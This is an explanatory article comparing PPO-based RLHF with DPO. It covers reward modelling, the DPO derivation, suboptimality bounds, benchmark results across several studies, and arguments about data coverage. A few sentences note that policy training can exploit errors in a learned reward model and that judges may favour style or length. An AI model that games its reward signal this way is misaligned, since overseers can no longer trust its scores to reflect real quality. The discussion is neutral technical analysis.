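# Do the performance gaps between PPO and DPO match statistical theory?

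## How PPO-based RLHF and DPO learn from the same preference data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO) both train a language model on human judgments of its answers. Both start from a model that can already predict text and imitate sample answers, and both use pairs of answers to the same prompt, labeled with the one a person preferred. In RLHF, as the term is used here, developers first fit a separate network to score answers and then train the language model to earn high scores, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO). DPO omits the scoring network and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

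PPO often outperforms DPO on benchmarks, sometimes by less than a point and sometimes by so much that the DPO model fails the task altogether. Theorists have proved bounds on how far each method can fall short when it has a limited number of preference pairs. Whether those bounds explain the benchmark gaps depends on what each method computes and from what information.

### From comparisons to a reward

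People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from a public dataset. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person comparing the answers preferred the second. A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, and $n$ is the number of pairs.

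To turn such records into a score, both methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-reward response has a 73% chance if the rewards differ by 1, and an 88% chance if they differ by 2. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can only be used to estimate differences between rewards, not their absolute levels.

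The labels are noisy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that its labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If the labelers all drew their choices independently from one Bradley–Terry model, a scorer that knew the true reward would match a single label between 73% and 84% of the time, depending on how difficulty varied across pairs. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2025) calls the assumption of one shared model unreasonable for labels pooled across many raters, but adopts it for most of its analysis, as nearly all papers in this literature do.

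The reward model is usually a pretrained language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. They fit it by maximum likelihood, which means minimizing

$$L_{\text{reward}}(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

If the reward is a linear function of features of the prompt and response, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. Most of the theory is about this linear case.

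In practice, $n$ is hard to determine because preference pairs may not be independent. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. Those pairs overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass. Grouping all the pairs from each prompt together fixed this. Applying a theorem that assumes $n$ independent pairs would overstate how much information such a dataset holds.

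### What PPO does with the reward

With a reward model in hand, RLHF looks for the policy (the language model, regarded as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses) that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the model before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from it, and the temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. Without the penalty, training tends to find responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

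PPO optimizes this objective in a loop. The current policy generates a response to each prompt in a batch. The reward model scores each finished response, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty token by token. A separate network, the value model, estimates the expected reward from a partial response. PPO then raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than expected and lowers the probability of those that led to less. It clips the ratio between the new and previous policies' probabilities to limit how far a single batch can move the policy. PPO is called "on-policy" because it then samples new responses from the updated policy.

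The objective does not determine many of these training settings. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports using a fixed penalty of $\beta = 0.05$, a sampling temperature of 0.7, and a value model initialized as a copy of the reward model. For runs with larger, 70-billion-parameter reward models, it reports a lower $\beta$ of 0.0325 because those runs did better with a weaker penalty. The same $\beta$ appears in the statistical bounds, where theorists can choose the value that makes the bound tightest.

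### How DPO removes the reward model

The method's originators, in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), started from the fact that the objective $J$ has an exact solution. For one prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting this into the objective and collecting terms gives

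$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\, r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. For example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards 1 and 0. The best policy gives the better response 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and more than 99.99% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$.

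The formula is useless as it stands, since $Z(x)$, the partition function, is a sum over every possible response. But it can be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains of the reward is a quantity that any policy defines, the implicit reward:

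$$\hat r_\pi(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

A response that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy has an implicit reward of about $2.3\beta$. The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with this expression in place of $r$:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(\hat r_\pi(x_i,y_{w,i}) - \hat r_\pi(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

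DPO training computes the probabilities of the two existing responses in each pair and classifies which one won. It needs no sampling and no value model.

The two losses are the same logistic regression on the same labels, as Swamy and colleagues stress, and under idealized conditions they lead to the same policy. However, the formula for $\pi^*$ gives the optimum over all conceivable policies, and a real network with a fixed number of parameters may be unable to represent it. The DPO loss also depends only on the probabilities of the two responses in each pair, so it does not directly control where the rest of the probability goes. Arguments about data coverage start from this point.

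### What information each method uses

Both methods learn from the labelled pairs. DPO uses only these pairs and the reference policy's probabilities for the responses in them. PPO also uses new responses sampled from the current policy, which the reward model scores with no human input, and it can sample them for prompts that have no labels. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts and ran PPO on 31,000 prompts without human labels.

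How much this adds depends on where the scores come from. When the scorer is a reward model fitted to the pairs, sampling more responses creates no new information about human preferences. Swamy and colleagues argue this from the data processing inequality, a theorem that computing on data cannot add information about their source. The extra prompts do add information about which requests the model will face. Sampling responses also adds information when the score comes from checking the answer. In the programming experiments in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), PPO received the result of running each new program against test cases, so every sample added information that no fixed set of pairs contained. A PPO lead on such a task combines the effect of the algorithm with the effect of better data.

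Iterative or online DPO lies between the two methods. It keeps the DPO loss but trains on new pairs sampled from the current policy and labeled by a reward model or a checker. Comparing it with PPO on the same labels therefore comes closer to isolating the effect of the algorithm.

### The suboptimality gap

Theorists compare the methods by the suboptimality gap, the true reward of the best policy minus that of the learned one. In the notation of Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*,

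$$G(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V_{r^*}(\pi') - V_{r^*}(\pi),$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward and $V_{r^*}(\pi)$ is its average over prompts and over the responses that $\pi$ produces. The KL penalty is absent from this definition, although both methods train with it. In the two-response example at $\beta = 1$, flawless training yields a policy with an average reward of 0.73 against a possible 1, so the gap is 0.27 with no error of any kind. For this reason Nika and colleagues split off the part that the penalty causes. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, keep the penalty inside their measure of performance instead, so that flawless training in the example scores a gap of zero. Numbers from the two papers are not interchangeable.

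The difference in true reward between a PPO model and a DPO model is the difference between their suboptimality gaps, because the best policy's reward cancels. Subtracting upper bounds on those gaps does not give the difference in reward. A bound limits the worst case over a whole class of problems, so the method with the looser bound may still do better on a given problem.

### Four sources of error

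Several kinds of failure can cause a performance gap between a trained policy and the best one, or between two trained policies, and the theorems cover some of these failures much more thoroughly than others.

*Estimation error* comes from having finitely many noisy pairs. A different sample of pairs would have given a different reward model or DPO policy. PPO's second stage adds more estimation error because it uses a limited number of prompts and sampled responses. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the errors from PPO's two stages separately. Estimation error shrinks as the samples grow.

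More preference pairs do not remove *misspecification*, which arises when the true reward lies outside the class of reward models or the optimal policy lies outside the class of policies. Shi and colleagues isolate it by assuming infinite data and perfect optimization, and they think it is common in practice. For example, one setup in the InstructGPT work paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion. DPO can also be misspecified. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) observes that a policy with limited parameters can express only implicit rewards on a restricted surface, which may not contain the true reward.

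*Optimization error* is the error that remains when training stops before reaching the minimum of its loss or settles on a poor solution. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) gives it a separate term, controlled by the size of the gradient at the end of training. This error can be large. Xu and colleagues ran PPO on introductory programming problems with test results as the reward, so reward model error could not contribute. The model solved 38.6% of the problems before PPO and 18.0% after a baseline version of it. Normalizing the reward signal, enlarging the batch and slowly updating the reference policy raised the result to 44.4%.

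*Proxy error* enters after training, when researchers evaluate the model. Nobody observes $r^*$ for a chat model, so Xu and colleagues scored their dialogue models with a separate reward model and with GPT-4 as a judge. Either one may give high scores to a style that people would not favour. For code, hidden test cases come much closer to measuring $r^*$.

Finite-sample bounds mainly cover estimation error. The central theorems of Nika and colleagues assume that an oracle solves every training problem exactly, that the true reward is linear in known features, and that the optimal policy's log-probabilities are also linear in features, up to normalization. They also assume that the data for the reward stage and the policy stage are independent, which can be arranged by splitting the pairs into two batches. The paper relaxes exact optimization in one section and the linear reward in another,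 but never both at once. The bounds do not include proxy error because the paper defines the gap using the true reward.

The bounds depend on the number of pairs, the number of parameters in the reward and in the policy, the temperature, and how well the pairs cover the relevant responses. An observed gap between PPO and DPO supports a bound only if it changes with those quantities. If estimation error is the cause, more pairs of the same kind should narrow the gap at roughly the rate in the theorem. A gap that stays the same as pairs are added suggests misspecification or poor coverage, and one that changes with the batch size on fixed data points to optimization. If the gap changes when a different judge reads the same responses, at least part of it comes from the measurement.

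## What the benchmark comparisons found

The first comparison of the two methods, in 2023, favored DPO. In 2024 one study found PPO far ahead and another found it ahead by less than a point. Since then, some results have favored PPO and others DPO. The studies differ in where PPO got its reward and in how they measured success, so their designs matter as much as the size of the gaps they found.

### The original DPO results

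*Direct Preference Optimization* tested DPO on three tasks. In the first, models continued film reviews and earned reward for positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so the researchers could measure performance exactly. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings and formed all six pairs from each set, or 150,000 pairs in total. They trained each method at several strengths of the KL penalty and plotted each policy's reward against its KL divergence from the reference policy. DPO earned more reward than the other methods at every level of divergence. These included PPO runs that used the classifier itself as the reward and so did not have to estimate it.

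The second task was summarizing Reddit posts. Both methods started from the same 6-billion-parameter GPT-J model, which had been trained on human-written summaries, and GPT-4 compared their output with human-written references. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token, DPO's summaries won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO's won 57%. On news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, which neither method was trained on, DPO won 36% and PPO won 26%.

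DPO's lead over PPO on Reddit posts depends on the judge and the judge's instructions. When people compared the two methods' summaries, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. The paper lists 272 respondents for this comparison, and if each made one choice, the 95% interval runs from about 52% to 64%. On the same matchup, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when its prompt asked for concision and 47% when the prompt asked only for the important points.

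For the third task, answering a single user message, the team tested a public model that others had trained with PPO on the same dialogue data, rather than training their own. They found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat a base model. They then sampled 128 responses per message and kept the one that a learned reward model scored highest, as a stand-in for PPO. DPO matched or beat this baseline, but that is only weak evidence about PPO itself.

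Shi and colleagues attribute PPO's losses in the paper's sentiment and summarization experiments to a poor reward model, because it started from GPT-2-large and trained for only three epochs. The paper's appendix gives that recipe only for the sentiment task, so readers can't tell from the paper whether the summarization reward model was weak. On the sentiment task, PPO also lost when it had the true reward. That loss has to come from the policy training, so a weak reward model cannot be the whole explanation.

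### Dialogue and safety with a tuned PPO

Xu and colleagues wanted to explain why DPO models often led academic benchmarks when ChatGPT and Claude relied on PPO. They suspected that academic PPO runs were poorly tuned, so they improved their own PPO implementation before comparing it with DPO on four datasets.

The HH-RLHF experiment used Llama-2-7B models trained on a collection of about 170,000 human comparisons between assistant responses. A reward model from the OpenAssistant project that was not used in training scored the results. The supervised starting model scored 0.532, DPO 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. PPO gained more than twice as much over the starting model as DPO did, and iterative DPO closed more than half of the gap between DPO and PPO.

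GPT-4 also compared the two models' answers to 100 test prompts. It saw each pair twice, with the order swapped, and the team counted inconsistent verdicts as ties. PPO won 42, DPO won 30, and 28 were ties. If the models were equally good, 72 decided comparisons would split at least this unevenly about one time in five. Human raters, four to each pair, also favored PPO, with 45% for PPO, 29% for DPO and 26% ties, but they agreed with GPT-4 only 60% of the time. When GPT-4 compared each model with the preferred responses in the dataset, PPO won 57% and DPO 55%. These judgments are consistent with a modest PPO lead, but 100 prompts are too few to establish one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, an October 2026 survey, still reprints the 42–30 split as evidence that DPO generalizes poorly when the preference data have limited coverage.

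The SafeRLHF dataset has more than 30,000 pairs, each labeled separately for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues merged the two labels by preferring the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. On Llama-2-7B, 95.8% of the DPO model's responses were safe, against 99.5% for PPO. Helpfulness differed more. Measured against Beaver, the dataset creators' own model, PPO scored +1.69 and DPO −2.86, below the supervised model's −2.12.

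Part of that difference comes from the data. The PPO figures come from a run on the full dataset, while the DPO figures match a run on a version from which the team had removed all pairs with two safe or two unsafe responses. Under the merging rule, only the pairs with two safe responses had labels that rewarded helpfulness. A DPO run that kept those pairs was much more helpful and less safe, so the gap in helpfulness is not due to the algorithms alone.

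### Code, where PPO had the true reward

Xu and colleagues found the widest gaps between PPO and DPO on programming problems. APPS, one of their two coding datasets, has test cases for each problem and three levels of difficulty. PPO received a reward of 10 when a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. APPS has no preference pairs, so for DPO they sampled five programs per problem from the base model and used the tests to separate correct from incorrect ones. When none passed, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred response. They call this method iterative DPO.

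The table shows the percentage of introductory problems that each model solved with at least one of five attempts.

| Code Llama size | Supervised model | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| 13B | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| 34B | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 |

Iterative DPO ended below the supervised model at every size, while PPO beat the supervised model only at the two larger sizes. From the smallest size to the largest, PPO led DPO by 8.5, 3.4 and 10.2 points, with no steady trend. On the hardest problems, the 34B model solved 3.9% before training, 3.7% after iterative DPO and 9.1% after PPO.

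CodeContests is a harder set of competition problems. It includes both correct and incorrect programs, which the team paired to make a fixed preference dataset. The model wrote 1,000 programs for each problem, and the team used public tests to choose ten for the hidden tests. The 34B supervised model solved 15.2% of the test problems. PPO raised this to 22.4%, iterative DPO lowered it to 3.2%, and DPO on the fixed pairs solved none. After one epoch, the DPO model produced many meaningless fragments of code. Slow learning from few pairs cannot by itself explain this gap, because DPO training destroyed an ability the model already had.

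On both coding tasks, PPO's reward came from test results, so errors in a fitted reward model cannot explain its scores. Shi and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues' experiments on SafeRLHF and APPS to support their own result that RLHF does better than DPO when the reward is accurate and the policy class is too limited. The reward was accurate on APPS, but on SafeRLHF it was a model fitted to preference labels.

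The tests also labeled the pairs for iterative DPO, so bad labels cannot explain why it did worse than PPO on APPS. But the team trained DPO on code for only one epoch because its performance was already deteriorating, while PPO ran for 16 epochs and the team kept the checkpoint that did best on validation problems. The comparison also depends heavily on how PPO is tuned, since the untuned PPO baseline scored far below iterative DPO on introductory APPS problems.

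### The same labeled pairs for both methods

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* comes much closer to a controlled comparison. The team started both methods from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and gave both the same labeled pairs. PPO's reward model learned only from those pairs, and PPO sampled responses to prompts from the same dataset. The team ran this comparison on five datasets, cutting the larger ones to 60,908 pairs. The fifth, from the website Chatbot Arena, had only 20,465. Eleven benchmarks measured six skills, and the overall score is the average of the six skill scores.

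PPO came out ahead on all five datasets, by these margins:

| Dataset | DPO | PPO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

The mean gap is 0.7 points, which the paper reports as significant at the 5% level in a paired t-test. The five differences give a p-value of about 0.04. The test accounts for variation between datasets, but not for how much the scores would change if the team retrained the model on the same data with a different random seed.

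The average gap is small, but the gaps on individual skills are larger. PPO led by 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, and trailed by 2.5 on truthfulness. Factuality and instruction following were almost level. Some of these gaps come largely from one dataset. Nearly all of the safety lead comes from Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, PPO was slightly behind on safety on average. The supervised model scored 91.8 on safety, so learning from Chatbot Arena's users made both models less safe, and PPO may have followed those users less closely. Without the safety scores, PPO would have trailed DPO on Chatbot Arena. Much of the truthfulness deficit comes from Nectar, where PPO trailed by 8 points.

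PPO's lead on coding is more consistent, since PPO scored higher on every dataset. The supervised model scored 45.1 on coding. Averaged over the five datasets, DPO lowered that to 43.5 and PPO raised it to 46.4, so slightly more than half of the gap comes from DPO's decline. The pattern resembles the CodeContests result on a much smaller scale, even though PPO's reward here came from general preference data and not from tests.

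The choice of dataset affected scores more than the choice of algorithm. When the team ran DPO on 14 preference datasets, the overall score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, a spread more than ten times the mean gap between the methods. UltraFeedback, with about 61,000 pairs, beat StackExchange and another web dataset with 500,000 each, so size did not determine which datasets did well.

For three datasets, the paper reports DPO's score on both the full and the reduced set, which allows a rough comparison between adding preference pairs and switching to PPO. DPO gained 0.3 points on HH-RLHF from 2.6 times as many pairs, 0.8 on Nectar from 3 times as many, and 1.1 on StackExchange from 8 times as many. In all three cases, DPO on the full set scored 0.2 to 0.5 points higher than PPO on the reduced set. These differences could be noise, but they suggest that PPO's advantage on these datasets is smaller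 than the gain from training DPO on roughly three to eight times as much data.

The team also tried a newer base model, Llama 3 8B. DPO scored 64.1, while PPO scored 64.9 with a reward model of the same size and 65.8 with a 70B reward model. One sentence in the paper describes DPO as the better method in this experiment, but this is probably a slip, since it contradicts both the scores and the paper's general conclusion. However, one PPO run with added math and coding prompts scored 58.9, below the supervised model's 61.3.

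### Comparisons since late 2024

PPO's small lead did not hold in the next major open project from the same institute. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report from the Allen Institute for AI on training open models, first compared several methods on UltraFeedback. The supervised checkpoint averaged 55.7, standard DPO 55.2, and PPO 54.5 or 55.5 depending on the KL penalty. A version of DPO that adjusts for response length scored from 46.8 to 57.3 as the team varied its settings, a range of more than ten points, while standard DPO and PPO differed by less than one.

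Later in the project, the Tulu 3 team trained a reward model on one of their own DPO data mixtures and ran PPO on the same prompts. PPO's average score was similar to DPO's but slightly lower. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one, so PPO used 14 times as much machine time. The team trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and thought more tuning might improve PPO's results. They chose DPO for preference data and kept PPO for tasks with checkable answers.

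Many comparisons from 2025 and 2026 replace PPO with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). Like PPO, GRPO trains on responses from the current policy, but it has no value model. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares GRPO and DPO training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The offline DPO runs used responses that the starting model generated before training, while the online runs generated new responses after every update. All runs on a task used the same source of rewards.

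For math, a program that checks final answers supplied the scores. On 500 math problems, the starting model scored 47.4%, offline DPO 53.7%, online DPO 58.7% and GRPO 58.1%, with standard errors between 1.2 and 1.6 points. For general instructions, an existing reward model supplied the scores. With GPT-4o as the judge, the win rate on AlpacaEval was 38.3% for offline DPO, 60.1% for online DPO and 55.0% for GRPO. On Arena-Hard, with the same judge, GRPO scored 54.3 and online DPO 50.4. The reward model favored long answers, and responses grew longer in the online runs, although the AlpacaEval win rates are corrected for length.

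The offline DPO model was well behind on both tasks, and changing the loss made little consistent difference once both methods had fresh samples. Gaps between PPO and standard DPO may therefore come mostly from PPO training on fresh samples while DPO trains on a fixed dataset.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found the largest gap in DPO's favor in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, much as the 2023 DPO paper did, and used GPT-5-nano to compare the output with reference summaries. DPO won 89.9% of the GPT-5-nano comparisons, GRPO 62.6% and PPO 44.3%. The supervised model that PPO started from won 59.6%, so PPO training made it worse. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the drop partly to PPO's known instability.

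On news articles the three methods scored almost the same, at 58.1% for DPO, 58.8% for GRPO and 59.7% for PPO. The differences on question answering were also modest. The team checked their judge against human annotators for question answering but not for summaries, so it is hard to know whether people would prefer DPO's Reddit summaries as strongly as the judge did. With a second model, OLMo-3-7B, DPO's win rate on Reddit posts ranged from 41% to 91% depending on the earlier supervised training, while PPO's stayed between 46% and 48%.

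Some recent comparisons do not show which method is better. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) reports 94.2% for DPO and 93.7% for online GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, but the model scored 94.0% before either kind of training. On 30 harder competition problems, GRPO solved six and DPO four. *StatLLaMA* (2026), a small project to build a model for statistics, used DPO after GRPO proved very sensitive to its settings.

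Developers now often use DPO and reinforcement learning one after the other. *Olmo 3* (2025) tested this by training a 7B model for 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, starting from either a supervised model or one that had also gone through DPO. Starting from the DPO model gave the best results overall. It kept its advantage on benchmarks that reinforcement learning did not improve, such as AlpacaEval, but the supervised model nearly caught up on AIME 2025 competition problems.

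*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes DPO as the most widely adopted method for training on preference data alone, and attributes this to its simplicity and efficiency. The study's small, curated mixture of DPO data outperformed larger individual datasets across a range of benchmarks. Like the UltraFeedback result, this shows that the number of pairs is a poor guide to performance when datasets differ in quality.

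### The gaps side by side

The table lists each gap as the PPO score, or the GRPO score where marked, minus the DPO score, so a negative number means that DPO led. The units differ between rows, so a gap of 10 on one benchmark may matter less than a gap of 2 on another.

| Study | Model and task | Preference data (*n*) | Source of reward for PPO or GRPO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Direct Preference Optimization* | GPT-2-large, film reviews | 150,000 pairs | Learned, or the true classifier | DPO ahead at every KL level |
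| *Direct Preference Optimization* | GPT-J 6B, Reddit summaries | Human comparisons | Learned reward model | −4 points in win rate |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, HH-RLHF | About 170,000 pairs | Learned reward model | +0.107 in reward; +0.040 against iterative DPO |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, SafeRLHF | Over 30,000 pairs, fewer for DPO after filtering | Learned reward model | +3.7 points in safety; +4.55 in helpfulness |
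| Xu and colleagues | Code Llama 34B, introductory APPS | Five sampled programs per problem | Test cases | +10.2 points against iterative DPO |
| Xu and colleagues | Code Llama 34B, CodeContests | Correct and incorrect programs from the dataset | Test cases | +22.4 points; +19.2 against iterative DPO |
| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | Tülu 2 13B, 11 benchmarks | 60,908 pairs (20,465 for Chatbot Arena) | Learned from the same pairs | +0.7 points on average |
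| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | Llama 3 8B, 11 benchmarks | UltraFeedback | Learned; 8B or 70B reward model | +0.8 or +1.7 points |
| *Tulu 3* | Early Tulu 3 checkpoint, average score | UltraFeedback | Learned from the same data | −0.7 or +0.3 points against standard DPO |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 500 math problems | Sampled responses | Answer checker | GRPO: +4.4 points against offline DPO; −0.6 against online DPO |
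| Lanchantin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval (GPT-4o judge) | Sampled responses to 1,000 prompts | Existing reward model | GRPO: +16.7 points against offline DPO; −5.1 against online DPO |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Reddit summaries | Human comparisons | Learned from the same comparisons | −45.6 points; GRPO: −27.3 |

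## The view that poor coverage of the preference data explains the gap

Some theorists think PPO outperforms DPO because it samples new responses during training. They argue that DPO can shift probability onto responses that nobody compared, and that PPO's KL penalty prevents this because it applies to every response the policy samples. On this view, DPO fails when the preference pairs have poor coverage, meaning they leave out many of the responses the trained policy produces.

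### A response that nobody compared

In Xu and colleagues' analysis, a PPO solution is a policy obtained by fitting a reward model perfectly to the preference pairs and then solving the KL-penalized objective exactly. They prove that every PPO solution also minimizes the DPO loss on the same pairs, but some policies that minimize the DPO loss are not PPO solutions (Theorem 4.1).

Every PPO solution also minimizes the DPO loss. Its implicit reward equals the fitted reward plus a constant for each prompt, so its DPO loss equals the reward model's loss, which is already at its minimum. If PPO can exploit an error in the reward model, DPO can therefore reach the same bad policy.

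Xu and colleagues use an example with three responses and a single pair, $y_1$ preferred to $y_2$, to show that the DPO set is larger.

| Policy | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimizes the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a policy gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, its DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$. The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b = 0$, for any $a > 0$. A policy with $b = 0$ that puts 0.9 on $y_3$ therefore has the same loss as one that always gives the preferred response. PPO can't produce that policy, because the optimal policy never gives a response whose reference probability is zero.

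The example depends on the reference policy giving $y_3$ zero probability, but a language model gives every sequence of tokens some positive probability. Suppose the reference policy gave $y_3$ a probability of 0.001 and split the rest evenly. At $\beta = 0.1$, PPO would then also put 0.9 on $y_3$ if the reward model mistakenly scored it 0.84 above $y_1$. Once every response has positive probability and rewards can take any value, the two sets no longer differ. Whether PPO avoids such a policy then depends on how large the reward model's errors are on responses that nobody compared.

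Xu and colleagues also ran an experiment with eight prompts and eight responses, using small neural networks as the policy and the reward model. They compared only some of the responses to each prompt, but the reference policy gave the others substantial probability. Both DPO and the reward model gave high values to some responses outside the data. In one case DPO raised the probability of such a response from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO trained against the flawed reward model but still kept these responses at low probability and found the best ones. Xu and colleagues credit the KL penalty for this and call narrow coverage the root cause of the errors.

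### Global coverage and coverage near the reference policy

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) give the most developed version of the argument in *The Importance of Online Data*. They object that earlier counterexamples let the learned reward be wrong by any amount, and that a preference with no noise, as in Xu and colleagues' single pair, requires an infinite difference in reward. They instead assume that the true reward always lies between $-R$ and $R$. They also assume that the responses in the pairs come from the reference policy, so the data cover a response well if the reference policy gives it often.

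Global coverage requires one constant that works for every possible policy:

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}} \quad \text{for all } \pi.$$

Language models do not have global coverage in any useful sense. One possible policy always gives the response that the reference policy gives least often, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least one divided by that response's probability. If a response has 100 tokens and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.1, the response has a probability of $10^{-100}$ and the constant is at least $10^{100}$.

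Song and colleagues use a form of partial coverage that requires the same inequality only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}$. These policies form a "KL ball" around the reference policy. The constant $C_{\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}}$ depends on the size of the ball and never exceeds $C_{\text{glo}}$.

### How the theorems separate the two methods

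Song and colleagues assume, in DPO's favor, that the squared difference between its implicit reward and the true reward, averaged over responses from the reference policy, is at most some small $\varepsilon$. This limits the error on typical responses but allows large errors on responses that the reference policy rarely or never gives.

Their Proposition 4.1 states that without global coverage, some policy meets this condition and still has a value of minus infinity under the KL-penalized objective. With the reference policy from the table above, true rewards of 1 for $y_1$ and 0 for $y_2$, and $\beta = 1$, the best policy again gives $y_1$ 73% of the time. Lowering the implicit reward of both responses by 0.1 shrinks their probabilities by about 10% and moves the lost 0.095 to $y_3$. Since the reference policy never gives $y_3$, the KL divergence is infinite. At $\beta = 0.05$, a common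 setting in practice, the same error of 0.1 would move 86% of the probability to $y_3$.

The DPO loss does not change, because it depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, and both have fallen equally. But the proposition shows only that such a policy exists. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* notes that it is unclear whether DPO training would ever produce one.

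Theorem 4.1 of Song and colleagues shows that global coverage is enough for DPO to succeed. Let $J$ be the KL-penalized objective with the true reward, and let $\Delta$ be the true reward minus the implicit reward. The proof has three steps.

1. The DPO policy is the best policy for its own implicit reward, so the KL terms drop out. The shortfall $J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}})$ is at most the average of $\Delta(x,y^1) - \Delta(x,y^2)$, where $y^1$ comes from the best policy and $y^2$ from the DPO policy.
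2. Global coverage allows the proof to replace both of these policies with the reference policy, at a cost of one factor of $C_{\text{glo}}$.
3. On responses from the reference policy, the average squared error is at most $\varepsilon$, so the shortfall is of order $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

With $n$ pairs, $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $1/n$, so the bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Offsetting a tenfold increase in the coverage constant therefore takes 100 times as many pairs.

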